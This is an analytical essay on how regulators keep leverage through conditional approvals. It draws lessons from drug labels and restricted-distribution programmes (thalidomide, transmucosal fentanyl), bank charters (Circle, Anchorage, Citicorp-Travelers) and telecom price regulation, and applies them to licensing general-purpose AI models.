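# Conditional Approvals for Technologies with Unforeseeable Uses: Lessons from Telecom, Drugs, Finance and Transport for Licensing AI Models

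## What a conditional approval is and when it still gives the regulator leverage

A conditional approval lets a firm, called the holder, sell or operate a technology on stated terms that bind the firm during or after deployment. Governments issue them for drugs, aircraft, banks and communications networks, among other things, and the terms vary widely. For example, a drug company may have to finish a clinical study after its drug goes on sale, and a new bank may have to keep to the business it described in its application. In each case the regulator lets the activity start before knowing everything it would like to, and tries to keep some means of acting later.

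Firms traditionally proved a product safe and effective before sale, and the agency looked again only occasionally, usually because of reports of harm to patients (McPhail, *Flexible Regulation of Health Technologies*). This suits gene and cell therapies badly because they often treat small groups of patients, so a firm struggles to collect enough evidence in advance. A conditional decision lets patients have the treatment while the evidence builds up. Agencies have made such decisions for decades, but McPhail notes that critics still fault them for poor transparency, weak enforcement and slow response to new findings.

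General-purpose AI models pose the same difficulty in a sharper form, because they can perform so many kinds of task and go into so many products that nobody can list their uses at release. *Certified Safe* (2024), a proposal for licensing the most capable models in the United States, includes writing a complete list of release requirements among its five major challenges. The legal position there is unsettled. A June 2026 executive order disclaims any mandatory licence for new models (quoted in Taft, *President Trump Signs Executive Order Seeking Government Review of AI Models*). But *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI* (Conner, 2026) describes an administration framework, still unpublished in October, as licensing in all but name.

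### What an approval does in law

An approval lifts a prohibition. *The Permit Power Revisited* (Biber and Ruhl, 2016) defines a permit as an agency's grant of permission "to do that which would otherwise be statutorily prohibited". A statute must give the agency this power, expressly or by implication. The agency must also have discretion, and a court must be able to review its decision. The prohibition gives the agency leverage because an agency that could refuse permission can usually agree on terms instead, within whatever limits the statute sets.

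Permits are a middle ground between allowing an activity without permission and banning it outright. Biber and Ruhl distinguish specific permits from general ones. An agency issues a specific permit to one applicant after studying that applicant's plans, and the activity is forbidden until then. A general permit covers a category of activity in advance, and anyone who qualifies may go ahead unless the agency withdraws the permission. Most of the approvals that matter for new technologies are specific permits.

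The *Administrative Procedure Act*, the US statute on how federal agencies act, counts an approval as a form of "license". It defines "licensing" to include conditioning, amending, suspending and withdrawing a license as well as granting one, so attaching terms is part of the same process as approving. Licensing ends in an order, which the Act distinguishes from a rule.

A condition in an approval binds only the holder, so an agency that wants to change it can argue with that holder alone about that holder's product. To change a general rule, which binds every firm in its class, the agency must normally publish a proposal, take comments and defend the result against a whole industry. But a new condition doesn't affect a rival selling a similar product under an older approval that lacks it. Tailored terms also take time and money from both sides, and the fixed part of that burden is heaviest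 for small firms. Biber and Ruhl therefore think individual permits are worth the trouble mainly where the possible harm or benefit is large.

### Preconditions and continuing conditions

An approval can carry preconditions, which the holder must meet before the approved activity may begin, and continuing conditions, which it must obey while the activity goes on. On 12 December 2025, the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which charters national banks in the United States, gave preliminary approval to a trust bank planned by Circle, the company behind USDC, a digital token meant to hold the value of one dollar. The approval letter included both kinds of condition (OCC, 2025).

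Before opening, the bank had to hire an outside auditor, have a security programme for customer information, and obtain the agency's written non-objection to its computer systems. Once open, it may conduct only the trust business in its plan. It must hold at least $6.05 million of tier 1 capital, the core funds that absorb a bank's losses, and keep liquid assets worth 180 days of operating expenses, in addition to the liquid part of that capital. To depart significantly from its plan, it must give 60 days' notice and then wait for written non-objection.

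If a bank misses a precondition, it does not open and the agency need not act, but a bank that breaks a continuing condition is already in business, so the agency has to notice the breach and respond. Approval thus shifts the burden of acting from the firm to the regulator. Although the firm holds a specific permit, in practice its position is close to that of a firm under a general permit, which is free to continue until someone stops it.

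The clause on changes of plan puts the burden back on the bank for one class of decisions, because the bank may not proceed without the OCC's non-objection. Biber and Ruhl describe the opposite arrangement, the notice-of-intent system, in which a firm announces what it will do and may proceed unless the agency moves to halt it. The OCC may also attach new conditions when it gives its non-objection, so it can revise the terms when a bank wants to enter a new business. This opportunity ends after three years of operation, when the notice clause and the capital floor lapse. The limit to trust business has no end date.

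Under the letter, the OCC may modify, suspend or rescind its decision until final approval if any interim development seems to warrant it. The approval expires if the bank has not opened within 18 months. After the bank opens, the OCC relies on the written conditions, which it can enforce under federal banking law, and on its ordinary supervisory powers. The letter also states that the approval is not a contract and leaves the agency's other powers intact, which makes it harder for the bank to argue later that the agency had promised not to change the terms.

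*Certified Safe* proposes the same two-part structure for AI. The developer would first run experiments to satisfy each requirement on an agreed list. The regulator would then issue a "model deployment card" and instructions for continued safety, which would set the terms of release and the precautions that must continue afterwards.

### Three ways to be caught out

Suppose a health agency approves a program for adults with diabetes living at home. The program reads a glucose sensor and sets the dose on an insulin pump. Three different kinds of surprise could follow.

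A known use may cause unexpected harm. For example, the program might give too much insulin to people with a fever, even when adults use it at home as the agency intended.

People may also find a new use for the same product. For example, hospitals might start running the program on newborn babies. The code would be the same, but the agency's evidence covered only adults.

The product itself may also change. Suppose the maker sends out an update that replaces the fixed dosing formula with one that adjusts itself to each patient's readings. The patients and the purpose are the same, but none of the pumps still runs the program the agency tested.

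A condition written for one of these surprises may be useless against another. Restricting the program to adults at home addresses hospital use but does nothing about fever, and requiring consent before updates does not protect the newborns. The surprises can also occur together, as when an update makes the program attractive to hospitals that had no interest in the old version.

### The devices

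Regulators have a fairly small stock of clauses for dealing with all this.

*Limits on use* confine the approval to named purposes, users or places, such as use by adults at home. With *retained jurisdiction*, the regulator reserves a general power to change or add terms after approval, not tied to any particular event. A *reopener* is narrower because it brings the terms back for review when a named event occurs or a threshold is reached, such as twenty hospital admissions for low blood sugar in a month. An *expiry clause*, also called a sunset, ends an approval or a condition on a set date unless the regulator renews it. If the clause covers the whole approval, the holder has to apply for renewal.

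*Study duties* require the holder to complete research after approval, called a confirmatory study, to show that the product works as expected. *Reporting duties* require it to tell the regulator about accidents and faults. *Suspension* temporarily halts the approved activity, and *withdrawal* ends the approval. A *growth cap* lets the activity continue but limits how many units, users or assets the holder may add until it meets a requirement.

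### Four questions about leverage

Leverage is the regulator's practical ability to change the holder's conduct after deployment, at a cost the regulator is willing to bear. A clause in a licence is at most one ingredient. Four questions bring out the rest:

1. Does the regulator learn of the problem?
2. Does it have the legal power to act?
3. Can it act before most of the harm happens?
4. Can it bear the cost of acting?

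A single "no" is enough to defeat the regulator.

Regulators can struggle to learn about new risks after they approve a product. Baldwin and Black (2008), in *Really Responsive Regulation*, point out that some harmful conduct goes undetected and some falls outside the rules altogether. Many agencies send their inspectors where their existing analysis puts the highest risk. Baldwin and Black warn that this method tends to miss risks the analysis does not already contain. A new use of an approved product very often poses such a risk.

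A regulator may lack some or all of the legal power it needs. In an earlier working-paper version of the same article, Black and Baldwin (2007) observe that legislators may not give regulators the necessary sanctions or investigative tools. Even where an agency can prosecute, courts often set fines too low to deter a calculating offender. A regulator has leverage only if it can order the approval holder to change its conduct, or can do something the holder would change its conduct to avoid.

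Whether a regulator acts in time depends on how quickly harm would occur if it did nothing. An agency that takes a year to respond is early if a product injures people over two decades, but too late if the injuries come all at once. *Certified Safe* recounts an American case from 1937, before federal law required evidence that new drugs were safe. The S.E. Massengill Company shipped 633 crates of a liquid strep medicine that contained diethylene glycol, a poison used in antifreeze. Doctors reported deaths about a month later. The Food and Drug Administration sent out nearly all its inspectors and chemists, who tracked down the remaining 234 gallons, but by then more than 100 people had died.

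The drawbacks of acting include lawsuits, staff time, political anger and, above all, the loss to people who use the product. They usually grow as more people come to depend on the product. Black and Baldwin give the example of revoking a major utility's licence, a sanction so severe that the regulator can never use it and so cannot credibly threaten it. Regulators also differ in how willing they are to accept these drawbacks, so two agencies facing the same ones may decide differently.

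### A strong power that changes nothing

The insulin program's licence could have a single continuing condition that lets the agency suspend it at any time, for any reason, with immediate effect. This would give the agency about as much legal power as a clause can.

By the third year 300,000 people use the program. In November the maker sends out the self-adjusting update. For the first few weeks, while the new formula adjusts to each patient's pattern, it sometimes gives far too much insulin. After that, the doses stabilize. Over the winter 900 people go to hospital. Their doctors record low blood sugar, a familiar complication of diabetes, and nobody has a duty to report the cases to the agency. The agency finds out in March, when a researcher compares records from several hospitals, and by then 850 of the 900 admissions have happened.

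So the agency learned late and could have prevented little. But even if a doctor had called in the first week, suspension would have switched off automatic dosing for 300,000 people at once. Many of them had not worked out a dose by hand in years, and clinics could not have retrained them in time. The agency might reasonably have expected suspension to cause more injuries than the fault. It would probably have sent the maker a stern letter instead, and the maker would have known that the agency considered suspension too dangerous.

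Nobody doubts that the agency could lawfully suspend the approval, but it lacked a flow of reports and a less drastic remedy. With the power to order the maker to restore the old formula, the agency could have acted on the day of the telephone call and placed very little burden on patients.

### Chosen cases and quiet threats

Past approvals in telecom, drugs, finance and transport offer the best available evidence on which regulatory tools continue to give regulators leverage, but that evidence is limited. Nobody has drawn a random sample of conditional approvals, so comparisons rely on selected cases, and the well-documented ones tend to be those that ended in an accident, a lawsuit or a public quarrel.

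Geddes, in *How the Cases You Choose Affect the Answers You Get*, shows how badly this can mislead. Scholars had studied five fast-growing economies (Taiwan, South Korea, Singapore, Brazil and Mexico), noticed that all five governments tightly controlled labour, and concluded that repressing labour helps growth. Geddes scored a much wider set of developing countries on a four-point scale of repression and compared the scores with growth from 1960 to 1982. The positive relationship disappeared. The slope was slightly negative, and repression accounted for about 7 per cent of the variation in growth. Similarly, finding that five disastrous approvals all lacked a reopener would not show that its absence contributed to the disasters, because many uneventful approvals may have lacked one too.

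Threats are also hard to evaluate because those that work leave few traces. *Selection Effects and Deterrence* (Fearon 2002) examines a dispute about military threats between states. One pair of researchers had counted 34 successes in 58 crises. Another pair, reviewing the same history, accepted only 10 of those crises as real tests and found at most two successes. Fearon argues that a state that expects firm resistance usually avoids a crisis, and one that presses on anyway is unusually determined. The most credible threats therefore tend to fail most often among the crises that do break out.

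Fearon was writing about states, but he expects the effect wherever the people whose choices produce a case also influence how it ends. Firms and their regulators fit that description. A holder that believes the agency will suspend its approval may fix the fault after one telephone call, leaving no order or court file. A holder that fights until it is publicly suspended probably had strong reasons to resist. Visible cases therefore probably make suspension powers look weaker than they are.

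A harm that no one detects also produces no case, which biases the record in the other direction. The absence of cases may mean that the threat worked, that the product never went wrong, or that the regulator never found out about the harm. Telling these apart takes other evidence, such as letters between the firm and the agency or a design change the firm made before any order. Even then, a case history can show how a clause worked or failed in one industry, but not how often such clauses work.

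## Why leverage weakens once people depend on a technology

The agency in the insulin example could lawfully suspend the program but had good reason not to, because 300,000 people relied on it. In *The Social Control of Technology* (1980), the British historian of science David Collingridge argued that attempts to control technology tend to end up in this position, a problem now known as the Collingridge dilemma. Genus and Stirling, in *Collingridge and the dilemma of control*, quote his conclusion that by the time the harmful consequences are apparent, "control has become costly and slow".

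The argument has four premises:

1. While a technology is new, society can change or stop it cheaply.
2. At that stage, nobody knows enough about its harmful consequences to justify doing so.
3. Once many people use the technology, the consequences become clear.
4. By then, changing it takes a long time and costs a great deal.

If all four are true, a regulator never has the knowledge and the means to act at the same time.

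People and firms adjust their behaviour to a technology, and some acquire an interest in keeping it. Collingridge called this process entrenchment. It raises what he called the control cost, the cost of remedying a decision that turns out to be mistaken. His cases included nuclear power, system-built high-rise housing, large irrigation schemes and the US space shuttle. He checked them for signs of inflexibility, such as long lead times, large units, heavy capital spending and dependence on specialised infrastructure.

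### Objections to the premises

Early control can be harder than Collingridge allowed. *Social Control of Technological Risks*, an article in the UCLA Law Review, observes that advocates of environmental controls often fail in their first attempt or two, even when the risk is well understood. An industry can argue that it is too small to matter or that no workable controls exist. Both arguments get weaker as the industry grows and engineers develop better controls. For example, governments let millions of polluting cars onto the road before they began to control emissions. Conditional approval gives the regulator more leverage at the start, because the firm can't begin until it has permission.

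Regulators can also foresee some risks early, because a new technology may carry familiar ones. A new kind of engine still burns fuel, and chemists can predict much of what comes out of the exhaust. According to the article, most of the major successes in managing environmental, health and safety risks over forty years involved familiar risks like these. The cases it lists as hard for regulators include risks that depend heavily on how people respond to an innovation, and technologies whose capabilities are "diffuse, expansive, and weakly defined". General-purpose AI models fit both descriptions.

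Knowledge of a technology may not improve with use. Severe accidents at nuclear plants and in aviation are so rare that most of the people who run these systems never see one, so years of smooth operation teach them little about the worst cases. Dependence can also distort what people are willing to believe. The article cites Ludwig, Hilborn and Walters, who argue that when nobody knows exactly how much exploitation of a fishery or similar resource is sustainable, political pressure pushes governments towards the optimistic estimates. A regulator may therefore face both serious disruption if it acts and a continuing dispute about whether anything is wrong.

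Late control sometimes works. Regulators caught up with car exhaust because the damage built up gradually, but the same delay could be disastrous if it led to a sudden or irreversible collapse. Nuclear power is a weaker example. Collingridge treated it as the clearest case of his dilemma, yet the United States has had only one large-scale commercial reactor failure, at Three Mile Island in 1979, and the radiation from it is projected to cause no deaths. The article credits layers of backup equipment and the small number of sites, run by technically competent organisations. Those precautions were mostly part of the system from the beginning, so the case supports early preparation more than late correction.

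Some technologies also stay easy to change. Collingridge recommended choosing them, and favoured systems made of many small units over a few very large ones. He called a technology insensitive to error if people could find and fix a mistake quickly and at little cost. Software that its maker can update remotely often meets this test. But a product that is easy to change can still be hard to withdraw, as the insulin program was.

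### When withdrawal is worth the cost

A simple rule shows how dependence affects the regulator's choice. The regulator withdraws approval only if

pH > D + C

Here p is the chance that the harm continues if the regulator does nothing, H is the size of that harm, D is the disruption to users, and C is the legal and political burden of acting. H, D and C must be in the same units.

Suppose p = 0.3, H = 100 and C = 10, so withdrawal avoids an expected harm of 30. The table compares withdrawal when few people depend on the product (D = 5) and when many do (D = 40). The last row shows a growth freeze, which stops new users joining but leaves existing users alone. The freeze removes half the harm, with D = 4 and C = 5.

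| Action | Expected harm avoided | Disruption (D) | Legal and political cost (C) | Net gain |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Withdraw early | 30 | 5 | 10 | +15 |
| Withdraw late | 30 | 40 | 10 | −20 |
| Freeze growth late | 15 | 4 | 5 | +6 |

The product is equally dangerous in all three rows. Withdrawal is no longer worthwhile once D reaches 20, whatever the regulator's legal powers. Dependence also raises the standard of evidence needed to justify withdrawal. When D is 5, withdrawal is worthwhile if the chance of continuing harm is above 15 per cent, but when D is 40, the chance must be above 50 per cent.

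Poor early knowledge makes this worse. If the first evidence supports only p = 0.1, the expected harm is 10 and withdrawal costs 15, so the regulator waits. Better evidence later raises p to 0.3, which would have justified withdrawal at the start, but by then D is 40 and the regulator still can't justify withdrawal. The product stays on the market even though each decision was reasonable when the regulator made it.

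The freeze is worthwhile at any p above 0.18 and keeps D from rising further. But it helps only if the harm grows with the number of users. It would have done little for the patients already using the faulty insulin program.

In practice, regulators may also withdraw approval less often than the rule implies they should. The agency bears much of C, through lawsuits and hostile hearings, while the public bears H and D. An agency that gives extra weight to its own troubles will leave an approval in place even when withdrawing it would do more good than harm. The approval holder can raise D by signing up customers quickly, so a firm that expects bad news has a reason to grow before it arrives.

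### The danger of a regulator that can change anything

Regulators that keep as much freedom as possible can discourage the investment that makes a technology useful. Economists call a contract incomplete when it doesn't settle what happens in every future event, and an approval for a technology with unforeseeable uses is almost certain to be incomplete. If the regulator alone may fill the gaps, it can wait until the firm has spent money it cannot recover and then impose terms the firm would have refused at the start. The firm will still carry on as long as its revenue covers its running costs. Economists call this problem hold-up, or regulatory opportunism when a regulator exploits it.

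Bouvard and Jullien (2025), in *Price cap regulation with limited commitment*, model a regulator that caps the price a network operator may charge and cares only about consumers. Let I be the cost of installing one unit of equipment and c its yearly running cost. Let r be the interest rate and δ the rate at which equipment wears out. If the regulator can commit to a price, the operator breaks even at

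c + (r + δ)I

Now suppose the regulator gets chances to revise the price at random times, on average λ times a year, and the operator expects it to cut the price to c at the first chance. The operator will then build a full-sized network only if the initial price is at least

c + (r + δ + λ)I

For example, let I = 100 and c = 5, with r and δ both at 5 per cent a year. The break-even price is 15. If the regulator gets a chance to revise the price once every ten years on average, λ is 0.1 and the break-even price rises to 25. Consumers pay at least 10 more each year until the regulator cuts the price, because the firm doesn't trust it to leave the price alone.

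The operator can also protect itself by building a smaller network. The regulator then needs more investment to serve everyone, so it has a reason to keep the price at 15. Consumers avoid the mark-up, but some get no service. Long-lasting equipment makes the regulator more tempted to cut the price, because the network keeps working for years after investment stops. When the regulator can revise the price repeatedly, the model can produce cycles in which high prices and investment alternate with low prices and decay.

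Orange, a telecom operator with an obvious interest in this conclusion, helped fund the research. But Blackmon and Zeckhauser, in *Fragile Commitments And The Regulatory Process*, find that even a regulator loyal only to consumers gains by committing itself to repay investors' capital. There is also some evidence from US electricity distribution, where firms have trouble trusting regulators' promises. Research described in Microeconomic Insights' *Infrastructure investment and regulation* estimated that utilities had invested too little in equipment that would reduce power cuts.

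These cases all concern prices, and a safety order is somewhat different. A regulator that demands an expensive repair after an accident may be doing exactly what it should. But a firm deciding whether to invest can't easily tell whether the regulator will make only justified demands or take advantage of the investment once it is made. The economist Pablo Spiller argues that the hazard of government opportunism makes regulation more rigid and formalistic. If so, fear of a regulator's discretion can produce terms too inflexible to deal with surprises.

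### What adaptive regulation offers

Advocates of adaptive regulation want regulators to keep the power to revise terms and to plan how they will use that power. *Adaptive Regulation of Emerging Technologies, Risks and Reactions* (2026) recommends this as the default for emerging technologies, with agencies reviewing their decisions periodically and updating them as they learn more, because regulators start with little information and the technologies keep changing. The paper adds that firms may circumvent a rule or organise a backlash against it, so regulators should prepare to cope with some harms as well as try to prevent them.

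This approach addresses the investor's worry by fixing the procedure in advance while leaving the outcome open. *Evidence-First Regulation* proposes two documents that would help: a "Learning Summary" to plan what the agency must measure over time, and a "Decision-Rule Table" to set out the value judgments that data cannot resolve. A firm that knows when reviews will happen, what evidence will count and how far the terms can change has a fair chance of estimating the cost before it invests. In the pricing example, a binding promise never to set the price below 15 would remove the need for a mark-up, even if the regulator could revise other terms every year.

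A specific list of measurements and permitted changes gives investors the most protection, but it is also the most likely to omit a use that nobody foresaw. And a review does not by itself reduce dependence. If the first review takes place in year five, when D has reached 40, the agency may be very well informed and still unable to justify withdrawal. It would need a less disruptive remedy, or users would need alternatives. Collingridge's advice to keep several technical options available would help provide those alternatives.

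### Citicorp and Travelers

The 1998 merger of Citicorp and Travelers shows what can happen to a condition when the regulator already knows about the problem and has the legal power to act. The Glass-Steagall Act of 1933 then restricted links between commercial banks and securities firms, and the Bank Holding Company Act of 1956 kept companies that owned banks out of most insurance. Travelers, an insurance and securities group with about $420 billion in assets, wanted to buy Citicorp, a bank group with $331 billion. When the companies announced the deal in April, they said they expected the insurance restrictions to change. Many objectors urged the Federal Reserve to wait until Congress had changed them.

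The Federal Reserve Board approved the merger on 23 September, by five votes to one according to CBS News' *Citibank-Travelers Merger OK'd*. It gave the combined company, Citigroup, two years from completion to sell, close or restructure the forbidden activities, which made up less than 15 per cent of its assets (Federal Reserve, 1998). The Board held that any new bank owner gets these two years "as a matter of right". The Board could add up to three more years, one at a time, if the delay would not harm the public interest. Citigroup could not buy other companies in forbidden lines of business in the meantime, but the Board did not demand a detailed plan for selling the insurers. In American Banker's *Citi-Travelers Gets the Nod For Financial Powerhouse*, the companies' lawyer said the restrictions were in line with their own proposals.

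In *Federal Reserve Approves Merger of Travelers and Citicorp* (1998), written a week after the approval, the law firm Simpson Thacher & Bartlett expected the Fed to allow the full five years unless Congress acted first. The firm thought Congress would find it easier to ratify what the Fed had already done than to authorize something new. It also thought the Fed could have refused the application because of the risks of insurance, as it had in 1985 when it turned down a Citibank plan to underwrite property and casualty insurance abroad.

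President Clinton signed the Gramm-Leach-Bliley Act on 12 November 1999, almost eleven months before the deadline. The act created the financial holding company, which could own banks, insurers and securities firms together (Mahon, *Financial Services Modernization Act of 1999 (Gramm-Leach-Bliley)*). It thereby removed most of the prohibition that had given the Fed's condition its force. Citigroup became a financial holding company in March 2000. Insurance Journal (2000) reported that the Fed then extended the October deadline by a year for the activities that were still forbidden, which accounted for less than 2 per cent of Citigroup's assets.

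The law professor Arthur Wilmarth argues in *Was Glass-Steagall's Demise Both Inevitable and Unimportant?* (CLS Blue Sky Blog, 2018) that the Citigroup merger forced Congress to choose between repealing the restrictions and making an enormous company break up within five years. On this account, the Fed let the dependence develop first, and the deadline then put pressure on Congress instead of Citigroup.

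I think — no regulator would have found the break-up painless, but the disruption to customers was probably smaller than this suggests.

The Fed found that Citigroup could comply without giving up its banks or changing the nature of its business, and that the sales should not raise concerns about its capital. An insurer that is sold whole can keep serving its policyholders. Customers had also had little more than a year to get used to the combined company when the law changed. Citigroup and its shareholders would have borne most of the loss, so in the withdrawal rule's terms the main obstacle was probably C, the political cost, rather than D.

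Wilmarth sets out and rejects a rival reading from the law professor Paul Mahoney, who argues that Glass-Steagall had little practical effect by 1999. In his account, money market funds already offered savers something close to a bank account, while securitisation and derivatives let banks compete with securities firms and insurers. The votes in Congress give this reading some support. The House passed a bill allowing banks to combine with securities firms and insurers by 214 to 213 in May 1998, and the Senate Banking Committee approved its own version by 16 to 2 twelve days before the Fed's decision. The SEC Historical Society also describes the reform as a "multi-decade, arduous effort".

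Wilmarth agrees that the old barriers had eroded, but blames regulators and courts for allowing it. He also notes that the loopholes never permitted full mergers between banks and insurers, so the banks still needed Congress. Even so, he reports that securities firms and insurers had joined the banks' campaign in 1997 and 1998, which makes repeal look likely even without Citigroup. The House vote is harder to interpret because it came a month after the companies announced their merger.

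Repeal was probably coming within a few years, and the merger probably hastened it. If so, the case is only modest evidence that dependence defeats regulators, because Citigroup could ignore much of the deadline by correctly predicting what Congress would do. According to Simpson Thacher & Bartlett, the Fed could have required a specific divestiture plan and chose not to. A plan requiring the first sales within a year would have made it riskier to rely on that prediction.

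## Approval for a stated use, and what happens when the use changes

A regulator worried about unforeseen uses could approve only the foreseen ones and forbid the rest. This would avoid much of Collingridge's dilemma, because nobody could come to depend on a use before the regulator had examined it. But an approval binds only its holder, who often doesn't decide how the product is used.

### What a drug label controls

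The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) approves a drug for the purposes listed on its label and reviews the maker's evidence for those purposes only. The maker may not promote the drug for anything else. But doctors may prescribe it for other purposes if they think it will help, a practice known as off-label prescribing.

Doctors often prescribe drugs for uses the FDA has not approved. *Patient-reported Outcomes as a Source of Evidence in Off-Label Prescribing* cites an estimate that 21 per cent of US prescriptions are off-label, and that 73 per cent of those lack scientific support. About 15 in every 100 prescriptions would therefore be for a use with neither FDA approval nor scientific support. The estimate comes from research on office-based doctors, and some fields have much higher rates. *Influence of data disclosures on physician decisions about off-label uses* puts the off-label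 share for cancer therapies at 50 to 75 per cent, and cites a large study in which 62 per cent of children's outpatient visits resulted in an off-label prescription.

A prescription without good evidence may still help the patient. Companies seldom test drugs on children or on people with rare diseases, so a doctor who kept to the label would sometimes have nothing to offer. Doctors also discover new uses by prescribing off-label. However, one doctor rarely sees enough patients to tell a real effect from a placebo effect or a natural recovery. And a company that already earns money from an off-label use has less reason to pay for a trial that might show the drug doesn't work for that use.

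The label therefore gives the FDA a good deal of control over what companies advertise but much less over what patients take. For a few dangerous drugs, the agency has also restricted who may prescribe, dispense and receive them.

### Thalidomide

Thalidomide went on sale in the 1950s as a sedative, and pregnant women took it for morning sickness. At least 10,000 babies were born with malformed limbs and other injuries before companies withdrew it, according to *Repurposing medicinal compounds for blood cancer treatment*. In 1964 a doctor gave it as a sedative to a patient with erythema nodosum leprosum, a painful inflammatory complication of leprosy. The patient's skin eruption disappeared within 48 hours, according to *Unrealized potential of drug repositioning in Europe during COVID-19 and beyond*. The FDA approved the drug for this complication in 1998.

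Researchers had already found by 1989 that thalidomide helped with several complications of HIV, and in 1994 they showed that it blocks the growth of new blood vessels, which tumours need. Doctors soon began giving it to people with multiple myeloma, a cancer of the bone marrow. The United States has only a couple of hundred new leprosy cases a year, so cancer patients quickly outnumbered the patients named on the label. *Recent clinical studies of the immunomodulatory drug (IMiD®) lenalidomide* described a label that still covered only the leprosy complication, with a myeloma application under review. The FDA approved that use in 2006, so for most of the eight years between the two approvals, the label did not cover most of the people taking the drug.

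The restricted-distribution programme worked much better than the label after the drug's use changed. Celgene, the manufacturer, ran the programme and required doctors, pharmacies and patients to register. Unregistered pharmacies could not get the drug. Women who could become pregnant had to use contraception and take regular pregnancy tests, and a prescription could cover no more than four weeks.

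None of these checks depended on the patient's diagnosis. A woman with myeloma took the same pregnancy tests as a woman with leprosy, and thalidomide was equally dangerous to a fetus in both cases. The FDA could therefore have kept control of the worst known risk even if it had not noticed the new use.

But the programme could control only the hazard it was designed for. Thalidomide also raises the risk of blood clots in myeloma patients, particularly when they take it with the steroid dexamethasone, the combination the FDA approved in 2006. Pregnancy tests do not reduce this risk, which came with the new use, and doctors had to learn of it from clinical trials and case reports.

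The limit on promotion was slow to have any effect. In 2017 Celgene, which denied wrongdoing, paid $280 million to settle a lawsuit alleging that it had marketed thalidomide and a related drug for unapproved cancer uses. The FDA had approved the myeloma use long before then, so the settlement may discourage other firms but could hardly have changed how doctors first began using the drug.

### Fast-acting fentanyl

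A similar programme had much less success with a group of opioid painkillers, which are sprays, lozenges and tablets that deliver fentanyl through the lining of the mouth or nose. The FDA approved them only for sudden pain in cancer patients who already take opioids around the clock ("opioid-tolerant" patients). In anyone else, the same dose may stop breathing.

The programme took full effect in March 2012. Prescribers and pharmacists had to complete training, patients had to sign an agreement about the risks, and distributors had to promise to supply only enrolled pharmacies. As written, these requirements look very similar to those of the thalidomide programme.

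Fleischman, Auth and colleagues (2019), in *Association of a Risk Evaluation and Mitigation Strategy Program With Transmucosal Fentanyl*, examined every claim for transmucosal fentanyl under Medicare's drug benefit from 2010 to 2014. Of the 99,601 prescriptions, 72 per cent went to patients with no cancer diagnosis that year. When the risk evaluation and mitigation programme began, prescribing dropped by 26.7 per cent. About a year later it started rising again and returned to nearly its old level, even though fewer doctors were prescribing. The initial drop was almost identical for patients with cancer (26.9 per cent) and without it (27.0 per cent), so the paperwork seems to have put off suitable and unsuitable patients alike.

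The study also found a lasting improvement. Before the programme, about 30 per cent of first prescriptions went to patients with no known opioid tolerance. That share fell by more than a fifth when the programme began and kept falling, including during the rebound. The trend for opioids in general did not show the same sudden drop in March 2012, which makes it more likely that the programme caused the change.

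The rebound coincided with the rise of a new spray, Subsys. Fleischman and colleagues point to reports that its manufacturer, Insys, used aggressive and possibly illegal sales methods and helped doctors and patients complete the programme's requirements. A jury convicted the company's founder of racketeering conspiracy in 2019. A determined seller could therefore make enrolment part of its sales process.

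Rollman, Heyward and colleagues (2019), in *Assessment of the FDA risk evaluation and mitigation strategy*, studied the programme's records, obtained through public records requests. Five years in, between 34.6 and 55.4 per cent of patients receiving the products were not opioid-tolerant (Managed Healthcare Executive, 2019). This is compatible with the falling share in the Medicare study, because that study measured a trend in first prescriptions up to 2014, while the programme's records relied on manufacturers' analyses of different claims data from later years. Fleischman and colleagues also used a fairly generous test of tolerance, counting any patient who had taken enough opioids in any one of several periods before the prescription.

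Ignorance of the rules explains little of the problem. A year after the programme began, only 11.6 per cent of surveyed prescribers wrongly thought that non-tolerant patients could have the products, yet many such patients got them. The programme had a plan for dealing with doctors who broke its terms, but Hasty and Fisher (2019), in *Risk Evaluation and Mitigation Strategy (REMS) program*, note that after five years there was no evidence that it had removed any prescriber for inappropriate prescribing.

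The FDA's own fifth-year review concluded that the programme "is not meeting its overall goal or most of the objectives", according to Medical Xpress (2019). The FDA had received seven assessments from the manufacturers by August 2018, when it consulted its outside advisers. It announced tighter rules in March 2019, a month after Rollman and colleagues published, and approved them in December 2020. Doctors must now document opioid tolerance with every outpatient prescription, and pharmacies must check for changes each time they dispense, according to the FDA's *Transmucosal Immediate-Release Fentanyl (TIRF) Medicines*. A patient registry helps the agency watch for misuse and overdose. Manufacturers have since discontinued the products, according to PharmaNow's *TIRF Manufacturers Discontinue Products*.

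The FDA took almost nine years to add a check of the patient's condition before a pharmacy dispenses fentanyl. The thalidomide programme had such a check from the beginning, while the first fentanyl programme mostly checked that people had received information. Thalidomide also had advantages that rules could not have created. A pregnancy test gives a quick and fairly clear answer, whereas working out opioid tolerance means going through a patient's recent prescriptions. And doctors hardly needed training to take thalidomide's dangers seriously.

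### New banks and their business plans

Bank regulators have an easier starting point, because a bank usually decides for itself what business to enter. The OCC approves a new national bank based on a business plan. As with Circle, its standard terms require the bank to obtain written non-objection before departing significantly from that plan, for example by entering a new line of business, using a different source of funding, or growing far beyond the forecast.

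The bank must return to the agency for permission to do anything very different from what it said in its plan, so the agency doesn't have to foresee each new activity. A list of forbidden activities would cover only those its drafters had thought of.

Circle's trust bank was one of five digital-asset firms that the OCC conditionally approved on the same day in December 2025. Two were new banks and three were state trust companies converting to national charters, and four of the five planned to issue stablecoins, tokens like Circle's USDC, according to Orrick's *OCC conditionally approves five bank charter applications focused on digital assets* (2025). The approvals limit the converting firms to trust business and bar them from taking deposits, according to Mondaq's *OCC Conditionally Approves Five Crypto-Focused National Trust Bank Charters*. The OCC gave Circle final approval in July 2026.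 Another new trust bank, conditionally approved in February 2026, must get clearance for major changes in leadership or strategy (Orrick, 2026).

In January 2021 the OCC conditionally approved the conversion of Anchorage, a South Dakota trust company that stored digital assets for institutions, into a national trust bank. As an enforceable condition, the bank had to enter into an operating agreement. The agreement covered capital, liquidity and the agency's expectations about risk management, according to Reg Report's *SD-chartered trust company gets conditional OCC approval for national trust bank charter* (2021). In April 2022 the OCC issued a consent order against the bank over weaknesses in its anti-money-laundering controls, and it lifted the order in August 2025. The agency was evidently willing to discipline a new kind of bank soon after approving it. But the order concerned a familiar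 duty, so it is weak evidence of how the OCC would handle an unexpected change of business.

Direct evidence about the business-plan condition is scarce, because banks that back down quietly leave no order behind. It should help that the bank knows when it is planning something new and that the OCC's examiners see its books. But for a new bank the condition commonly lasts three years, as Circle's does. Orrick (2025) reports the same period for a bank that received preliminary conditional approval in October 2025 and plans to serve technology companies and very wealthy people who use virtual currencies. A bank could wait until the fourth year before trying something its regulator never considered.

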